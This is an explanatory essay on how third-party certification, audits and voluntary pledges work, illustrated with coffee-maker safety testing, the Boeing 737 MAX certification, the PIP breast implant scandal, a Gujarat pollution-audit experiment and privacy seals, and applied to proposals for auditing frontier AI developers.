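# Third-party certification and voluntary pledges: how they are enforced, and what certifying frontier AI would require

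## What a certification scheme is made of

In third-party certification, an examiner independent of both the maker and the buyer formally declares that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Some certificates are optional and mainly help to sell goods. Others are compulsory. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner without one, and the same is true of many medical devices.

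Buyers need certification because they cannot see what they are buying. A coffee maker with insulation bad enough to give someone a shock looks exactly like a safe one. The manufacturer knows far more because it designed and tested the machine, but it also earns money on each one it sells, which gives it a reason to call the machine safe whatever the tests showed. Buyers could run their own tests, though these would cost more than the machine and every buyer would have to repeat them. An outsider can test once on everyone's behalf, but buyers then need a reason to believe the outsider.

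A certification scheme consists mostly of the arrangements around the examiner. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). "Conformity assessment" is the umbrella term for showing that something meets requirements, and a "scheme" is the full set of activities and rules for one class of products. Carnahan and Phelps warn that leaving out one activity, or doing it badly, can undermine confidence in the whole result.

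### One coffee maker, six parts

A certification scheme with any force has a standard, an examiner, a body that approves examiners, access to evidence, a certificate that carries conditions and expires, and a sanction. The certification of electric coffee makers for restaurant kitchens in the United States has all six.

The standard is a document that states what the machine must do or withstand, precisely enough for a tester to check. Private standards organisations write product standards; the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), does not, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*. An NRTL, or "nationally recognized testing laboratory", is the official name for an approved examiner. The federal rule on these laboratories, in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*,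 normally calls for a standard that provides an adequate level of safety and that industry, experts, users and consumers all had a chance to influence. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that specify performance rather than design. For example, requiring a water pipe to hold a given pressure, rather than to be copper of a given gauge, leaves the manufacturer free to choose the material.

The examiner in this example is UL Solutions, a testing company based in Illinois. According to its guide for manufacturers, *FUStart* (2023), the manufacturer sends in the coffee maker, engineers test and inspect it against the requirements, and UL then authorises the manufacturer to put the UL Mark on the machine. The federal rule requires such a laboratory to be completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests, and of the employers who will use them.

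OSHA approves the examiners. Its staff review a laboratory's application and generally visit the site. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments for at least 30 days, and grants recognition for five years at a time. Recognition covers only particular standards and premises. To revoke it, OSHA must first write to the laboratory and allow time for correction. Revocation then takes effect in 60 days unless the laboratory fixes the fault or asks for a hearing, where OSHA carries the burden of proof. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported the removal of Applied Research Laboratories from the programme. The general word for approving examiners is accreditation, which ISO defines as a third-party statement that an assessment body is competent for specific tasks. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies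 vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although some also submit to assessment by their peers.

Access to evidence matters because the laboratory test covers only the sample the manufacturer chose to send, and the factory could switch to a cheaper heating element the following month. According to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*, its factory inspections are meant to confirm that the product on the line matches the one originally evaluated. For electrical appliances, the visits are normally unannounced and usually happen at least four times a year. The manufacturer must let the field engineer in immediately, keep test records, and be able to trace components to their source. UL can also pick samples from the factory or the open market and send them back for testing.

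A coffee maker's certificate consists of the mark on the machine and a document that describes the authorised construction and lists the factories that may apply the mark. Where UL requires a first inspection of a new factory, the manufacturer may not ship marked products until the factory passes. A manufacturer that changes the design has to submit the change, and if it ships in the meantime, it does so at its own risk. Inspections continue for as long as the certification lasts.

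The last component is the sanction, which in this scheme is partly private and partly public. A field engineer who finds a fault issues a "variation notice", and the manufacturer must bring the affected machines into line, remove the mark from them or scrap them. If the discrepancies are serious, UL Solutions can end production under the mark. It can also publicly warn about companies that use the mark without permission. In May 2026 UL Solutions (2026) warned the public about ceiling lights from a Toronto seller that carried an unauthorised mark, and recommended taking them out of service.

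OSHA has authority over employers but not manufacturers, so it cannot order manufacturers to certify their products. Its standards instead require laboratory approval for 39 types of product used in the workplace, and its inspectors look for the laboratory's mark and can penalise employers whose products lack it. Manufacturers seek certification because their customers would otherwise break the law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors also relies on the buyer's power over its suppliers.

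### Certificates, audits, licences, declarations and pledges

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and the differences decide how much an outsider can rely on each.

An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a report. ISO defines it as a "systematic, independent, documented process". An auditor who finds ten faults and lists them has completed the audit. To produce a certificate, somebody must then declare that the requirements are met, and a scheme can omit this step. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a 2026 state law that requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law does not create a certificate.

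A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. A certificate is evidence, and a government may or may not require one before granting permission. A laboratory that certifies a coffee maker does not license anyone, and OSHA stresses that recognizing a laboratory does not mean endorsing the equipment it certifies.

Self-assessment is a company's own finding that it meets a standard. ISO calls the formal version a supplier's declaration of conformity. One example is the CE mark on goods in Europe, which OSHA describes as a sign that the manufacturer has declared the product to meet EU requirements. OSHA does not accept it in place of a laboratory's mark. Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators and buyers generally use self-assessment where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist for selling bad products, or where somebody can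 pull those products from the market. OSHA accepts a manufacturer's own test data for custom-made equipment, provided the employer keeps the data ready for inspection. A declaration is more credible when the company can be prosecuted for making a false one, so the penalties matter as much as the declaration itself.

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. Unlike a declaration, which describes a product as it is now, a pledge concerns the company's future behavior. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to self-regulation, describes the commitment as voluntary and nonbinding.

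A scheme can be voluntary and still require independent checks. American manufacturers don't have to join Energy Star, the US government's energy efficiency label, but those that want the label must get independent certification.

### Products, processes and whole organisations

A certificate for the coffee maker covers one design from named factories. Many of the best-known certificates instead cover how a company manages its work. ISO 9001, for example, is a standard for quality management, and ISO 27001 is one for information security. An auditor checks that the company has the required policies and procedures within a stated scope and that its staff follow them, then returns periodically. Such a certificate does not show that any particular product is safe, because a factory could follow its procedures consistently and still make a badly designed coffee maker.

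Examining an organisation as a whole is more ambitious than either. It means asking whether the company's products, equipment, staff and decisions together keep the risks within bounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outside examiners of the leading AI companies should work at this level. It attributes risk to digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and calls it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole. The case for this view is stronger in AI than in household goods because an AI model, unlike an unsold coffee maker, can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, before there is any product to certify.

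However, the broader the thing being certified, the harder it is to write the standard. Testers can measure the current that leaks from a heating element, but there is no agreed unit for "sound safety decisions", so an examiner who certifies an organisation has to rely much more on judgement.

### What a true certificate can leave out

A certificate can be accurate and still tell the buyer very little, because it certifies only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that addresses the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but omits the heating element. A pot could legitimately earn the mark and still start a kitchen fire. A buyer who took the mark to mean the whole pot was safe would be reading more into it than the examiner claimed.

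Sampling narrows the claim further, because inspection generally shows only that the inspected items, or the batch they came from, meet the requirements. Conclusions about any other items are inferred from the sample.

Certification schemes also use surveillance, which means repeating some or all of the original checks, because an examiner can only describe what he or she saw on a given day. For radio transmitters, the US Federal Communications Commission requires its private certifiers to obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace, test them, and report every year. A few visits a year are enough for a coffee maker, whose design may stay the same for years, but software changes faster. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as users change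 their habits. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding, letting the finding lapse when a condition fails, and conducting new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They also want each audit to carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it justifies.

### Frontier AI and the missing certificate

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the software around them, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have instead used a threshold for computing power. The engrossed text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the final act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later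 fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer, and one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer. California's law, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, also covers developers who intend to use that much computing power. A computing threshold is easy to check against a company's records, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. A definition based on the best current systems stays up to date as the field advances, but somebody has to judge which systems meet it.

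As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to obtain a certificate before releasing a frontier AI model. The Common Dreams piece also reports no licensing, no compulsory independent testing before release, and no legal authority to halt a dangerous system. However, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls stopped access to two models from the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026, and access resumed on 1 July. A government can therefore stop a model through trade law, without a safety standard or an examiner.

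The states have gone part of the way. The engrossed Illinois text bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a registration requirement, which lets officials know which developers operate in the state but involves no finding that a model is safe. California has passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they do not make an audit a condition of doing business. In Congress, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported a draft that would let the federal government block releases, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* covered a senator's plan for independent audits before release. Neither had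 become law by early December.

A frontier certificate would therefore need most of the coffee maker's six parts built from scratch. Somebody would have to examine the developer, and that could be a regulator, the developer's own staff acting on a regulator's behalf, or a private firm. Somebody would also have to pay, which is awkward even in the simple case, because the coffee maker's manufacturer asks the laboratory for a price quotation. Somebody would have to be able to refuse a certificate to a company with billions of dollars riding on a release, and there would have to be consequences for a company that lied to its examiner. In the meantime, much of what AI developers offer is promises, which raises the question of whether companies that made such promises, in AI and before that in cybersecurity, kept them when nobody had the job of checking.

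## Who examines the product: regulators, delegated staff and private certifiers

Government-approved private laboratories certify coffee makers. Governments have made other arrangements for products that can kill many people at once or that surgeons put inside the body. In American aviation, the regulator issues the certificates, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the examining on the regulator's behalf. In the European Union (EU), private firms certify medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses which firm to hire. Both arrangements have failed badly. American examiners approved the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in five months, and a European certifier approved a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

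### How an airliner gets its certificates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves the design of an aircraft, the factory that will build it and then each aircraft that leaves the factory. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides this process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which permits manufacture in volume.

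The FAA then settles the "certification basis", the set of rules that the design has to meet. Unlike the standard for a coffee maker, which exists before anyone designs the machine, the standard for an aircraft is partly negotiated. The FAA can write special conditions for novel features that the existing rules do not cover. It can also grant exemptions, or accept an unconventional solution that it finds as safe as the one in the rules.

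Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for proving compliance with each regulation. The plan specifies the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it intends to use, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. During the test phase, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the design, then authorise and oversee flight tests. The manufacturer still supplies most of the evidence, including the engineering data and the safety assessments.

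The manufacturer is also legally responsible for showing compliance. Under the federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, it must explain to the FAA how it has done so and sign a statement of compliance. A manufacturer that meets the rules has a right to the certificate. The FAA can refuse one if it finds the design breaks a rule or has an unsafe feature, but not because it has a low opinion of the company.

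A type certificate covers only the design. Every aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the definitions in eCFR, an airworthiness approval certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. After delivery, the FAA can still issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or change aircraft in service, and in an emergency it can ground a whole fleet.

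### Examiners on the manufacturer's payroll

The FAA lets approved companies do some certification tasks on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years. The unit's members, called authorised representatives, are Boeing employees who judge whether Boeing's designs and aircraft comply with federal rules.

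The FAA delegates partly because the people who know a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that built it, and because the agency would need many more engineers to repeat their work. The FAA also argues that delegating routine tasks gives its inspectors more time to find risks early in production.

Independence is harder to secure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, at the height of work on the MAX. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The true shares could be lower, because unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but Boeing was surveying its own staff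 and had no interest in finding a problem.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing sought to amend the old type certificate instead of getting a new one. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again each time the pilots corrected.

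The problems with the 737 MAX's certification began with the choice of rules. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that reports faults and helps the crew decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The House committee's staff think such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion on both flights that crashed.

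Minutes of a June 2013 meeting show that Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS to the regulator as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorised representative agreed, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

The safety-critical label mattered because the FAA looks hardest at the systems whose failure would be worst. Engineers rate each possible failure by its effects, and the worse the effects, the less likely the failure has to be. Boeing did not give MCAS that label, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counteract a false activation. Federal guidelines allow four seconds for that reaction, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Four authorised representatives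 knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing also considered a separate analysis of possible failures an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to approve it. The analysis rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely, according to The Columbian's report on the findings of the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.

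In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. According to the inspector general's account, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training said they did not. Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing it.

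The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then issued an emergency directive on how crews should handle a false sensor reading that did not name MCAS. It carried out its first detailed review of the system in January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

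Boeing also kept delivering MAX aircraft after learning of a defect. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative who knew about the defect did not inform the FAA. An airworthiness certificate is meant to confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design, so the certificates for these aircraft were wrong about something an examiner could have checked on each one.

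### Why following the process did not help

The House committee's staff, writing for one party's chairman, blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG), who had no such allegiance, agreed with much of this. The OIG found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, that guidance on fitting new technology into old designs was inadequate, and that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not make its staff independent enough. But it also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX. The House staff likewise acknowledge that authorised representatives did not always break a rule when they stayed silent, and that Boeing had no obligation to hand over the simulator result.

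An examiner can therefore complete every required step and still miss the main hazard if the company decides which facts the examination covers. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that, almost two years after the second crash, the inspector general still thought the FAA had much work to do on its certification guidance and processes. The FAA had also commissioned a review from a panel of its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA never treated MCAS as a complete and integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*), so each reader saw only part of it.

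Opinions differ on whether delegation itself was the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), thought the FAA had left too much to Boeing. But according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, it also held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The House inquiry suggests that delegation was not the only problem, because FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. Government employees may therefore be independent of a manufacturer on paper and still have managers who side with it. In an internal FAA survey, 43% of respondents believed that the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed that it would not address safety concerns.

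### Penalties, reform and restored powers

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a settlement that deferred prosecution. Most of the money compensated airlines, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement, but in November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case at the department's request.

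Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, in the text on CustomsMobile, addresses what happened with MCAS by requiring the FAA to make any applicant seeking to amend an airliner's type certificate disclose all new systems, and all intended changes to existing ones, in a single document at the start. The law also tightened the FAA's control over who may serve in a company's delegated unit and created penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) adds that the law required more documentation of safety assessments and more evaluation of how pilots behave. The disclosure rule depends on the applicant's candour because it covers changes "then known" to the company, and Boeing expanded the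 powers of MCAS midway through the project.

Meanwhile the FAA took back some of the work. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. After letting the aircraft fly again, the FAA continued to issue the certificates for all newly built MAXs itself, inspecting each one in person. In 2022 it also stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 787 because of production faults. These targeted sanctions left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place.

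The production side failed again in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA capped MAX output and, according to Fortune (2025), sought $3.1 million in fines over a series of alleged violations that included this incident. For a company of Boeing's size, the cap was probably a much heavier sanction than the fines. Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight* puts the original cap at 38 aircraft a month, which the FAA raised to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in March 2026.

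Boeing recovered its certification powers in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a rough experiment, since the same factories built the aircraft and only the examiner changed. Over eight months the FAA saw comparable quality findings whoever issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing for both models. This is decent evidence about how well a Boeing unit checks finished aircraft when it knows the FAA is comparing results. It is not evidence about whether an authorised representative would now report an awkward fact about a new design, which is where the MAX certification failed.

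The FAA has kept more of the design work for itself. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts before certifying the MAX 7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026 (FAA, 2026). The approval took almost a decade. The larger MAX 10 followed on 20 October, and Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. The MAX 10's changes include an improved angle-of-attack system.

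### Europe's private certifiers

EU member states designate private certifiers, called notified bodies, to assess particular kinds of medical device under EU law. No public authority in the EU certifies these devices the way the FAA certifies aircraft. A certificate from any one notified body allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for a few categories of AI system.

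Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer first works out its product's risk class. For the simplest devices, such as a walking frame, it declares compliance itself. For riskier devices, it picks a notified body, signs a contract and pays the fees. It may not apply to several bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient examiner.

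The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, from design and purchasing to the correction of faults. It also reviews the technical file, which contains the design, materials, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. It assesses the file for each high-risk implant, but samples files for many lower-risk products. If the result is satisfactory, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark with the notified body's number beside it.

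The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year for the life of the certificate, which it can suspend, restrict or withdraw. National authorities monitor products on the market and can order their removal. The state therefore supervises the private firm that decides whether a product can be sold, and checks the product itself only after it goes on sale.

### The PIP breast implants

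Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was its notified body from the late 1990s under an older EU directive, and assessed PIP's quality system and design file. The file described a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body.

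According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The claimant, a German woman who had her implants removed on medical advice, argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

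French surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 the French medicines and devices regulator inspected the factory, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. PIP had collapsed, so patients sought compensation from the certifier.

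The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine when a certifier that failed to do this was liable to patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claimant's case later in 2017, but in a separate case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients for breaching its duties. French courts reached conflicting decisions for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always said that PIP deceived it.

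TÜV Rheinland's defence has some force, since a quality audit is poorly suited to catching a company that keeps false records and hides materials before a visit. But it also shows how little the certificate covered. TÜV Rheinland had examined a description of an implant and a set of procedures, while many patients and surgeons took the CE mark as assurance about the implant itself. Of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

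### Stricter certifiers, and too few of them

The 2017 regulation addressed the gaps that PIP had exploited. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples from the production line or the market. A member state can no longer approve a certifier on its own judgement alone, because experts from the European Commission and other member states join the assessment. Authorities also re-examine each notified body periodically.

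Every existing notified body had to qualify again, and many did not try or took years to succeed. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had qualified, far fewer than under the old rules. They had to assess a backlog of new products and thousands of older devices whose certificates were expiring. Manufacturers commonly waited more than a year for a certificate, and some warned that they would withdraw devices that hospitals needed.

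In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 for the higher-risk classes and the end of 2028 for the others, provided that manufacturers had applied for certification and still met the old requirements. The products that prompted the stricter rules could therefore stay on sale under their old certificates for more than a decade after the EU adopted those rules.

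In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision, which would replace the fixed five-year life of certificates with periodic reviews and reduce the burden on manufacturers and notified bodies. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it. The Commission argues that rules too heavy for the available examiners keep useful devices from patients, and the shortage supports this argument. But part of the burden is the checks that TÜV Rheinland did not make at PIP.

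### Refusal, expertise and discovery

The FAA has more power to refuse a product than a notified body does. A manufacturer it turns down has no other American regulator to apply to, and the agency can also hold back a factory's output or ground aircraft already in service. A notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but only a public authority can force the product off the market. The notified body also loses a customer when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, and a manufacturer it has refused may apply to another body after disclosing the refusal.

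Expertise is hard to combine with independence. The FAA relies on the manufacturer's own staff, who understand the design in detail, but this leaves it dependent on what they choose to pass on. A notified body employs its own assessors, so it does not rely on people loyal to the manufacturer. But the EU found after 2017 that it could not require more competence of these bodies and still have enough of them. Frontier AI has both problems, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

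The examiner did not discover the fault in either case. Two crashes exposed MCAS, and whistleblowers and some 600,000 pages of records obtained by congressional investigators later revealed more. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times even while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. At PIP, surgeons removing ruptured implants raised the alarm, and a government inspectorate that had no contract with the company then found the silicone. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland's fees, and Boeing paid the salaries of its authorised representatives.

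## Who pays the examiner, and how that changes the findings

Manufacturers, listed companies and websites usually choose their own examiner, as PIP did, pay its fee and decide later whether to hire it again. An examiner that reports a failure may lose that client and others hoping for an easy pass, but it can keep collecting fees by passing everyone until somebody finds out.

The arrangement gives examiners a motive to go easy on their clients, but that does not prove they do. To find out, someone has to examine the same thing again and compare the results. Researchers have done this for factories in India and, with a less precise measure, for websites, and an American regulator does it every year for company audits.

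### When an honest report pays

An examiner that cares only about money will report truthfully if

*p* × *L* > *V*

Here *p* is the probability that somebody exposes a false report, *L* is what the examiner then loses in fines, other clients and perhaps its licence, and *V* is the value of keeping the client.

In an invented example, a client brings a certifier $50,000 of profit a year and would stay for six more years, so *V* is $300,000. A false certificate that came to light would cost the certifier $2 million. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 15%, which is $300,000 divided by $2 million. If a regulator rechecks one certificate in fifty, the expected loss from lying is $40,000, so lying is more profitable. Rechecking one in five raises the expected loss to $400,000, which is enough to make honesty more profitable. If the client were ten times as valuable,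 *V* would be $3 million, more than the certifier could lose, and lying would be more profitable even if exposure were certain.

A reformer can therefore raise the chance of exposure, raise the penalty, or reduce what the examiner gains by pleasing the client. If someone other than the client picks the examiner and pays it the same whatever it reports, *V* falls close to zero and a small risk of exposure is enough to deter false reports. The formula leaves out another temptation, the money an examiner saves by inventing results instead of running the tests.

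### Polluting plants in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

Auditors needed relevant degrees and a fresh approval from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly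 reviewed them, and industry went to court, without success, to have the audits scrapped because the regulator was not following them up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). It covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits of this kind. They put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

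Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings unannounced, for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

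Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without the auditors expecting it. For suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the colleges', fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

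The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Better auditors joining the new scheme does not fully explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants under both sets of rules, and those firms reported more pollution where the client was not paying them. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argue that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. Some of the bias may be unconscious, but in Gujarat most of the false reporting disappeared when the incentives changed.

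Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit.

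The finding about pollution is weaker than the finding about false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that rechecking teams might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

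The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The experiment also concerned quantities that a second team could remeasure a few days later with the same equipment. An auditor's judgement of a whole organisation would be much harder to recheck.

### Privacy seals and adverse selection

The plants in Gujarat had to submit audits. Where certification is optional, companies also decide whether to seek it, which can distort the results even if the examiner treats every applicant alike.

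TRUSTe, founded in 1997, certified websites' privacy practices for fees of up to $7,999 a year and let certified sites display a seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal. To measure behaviour that visitors could not easily see, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

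Edelman matched these ratings to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

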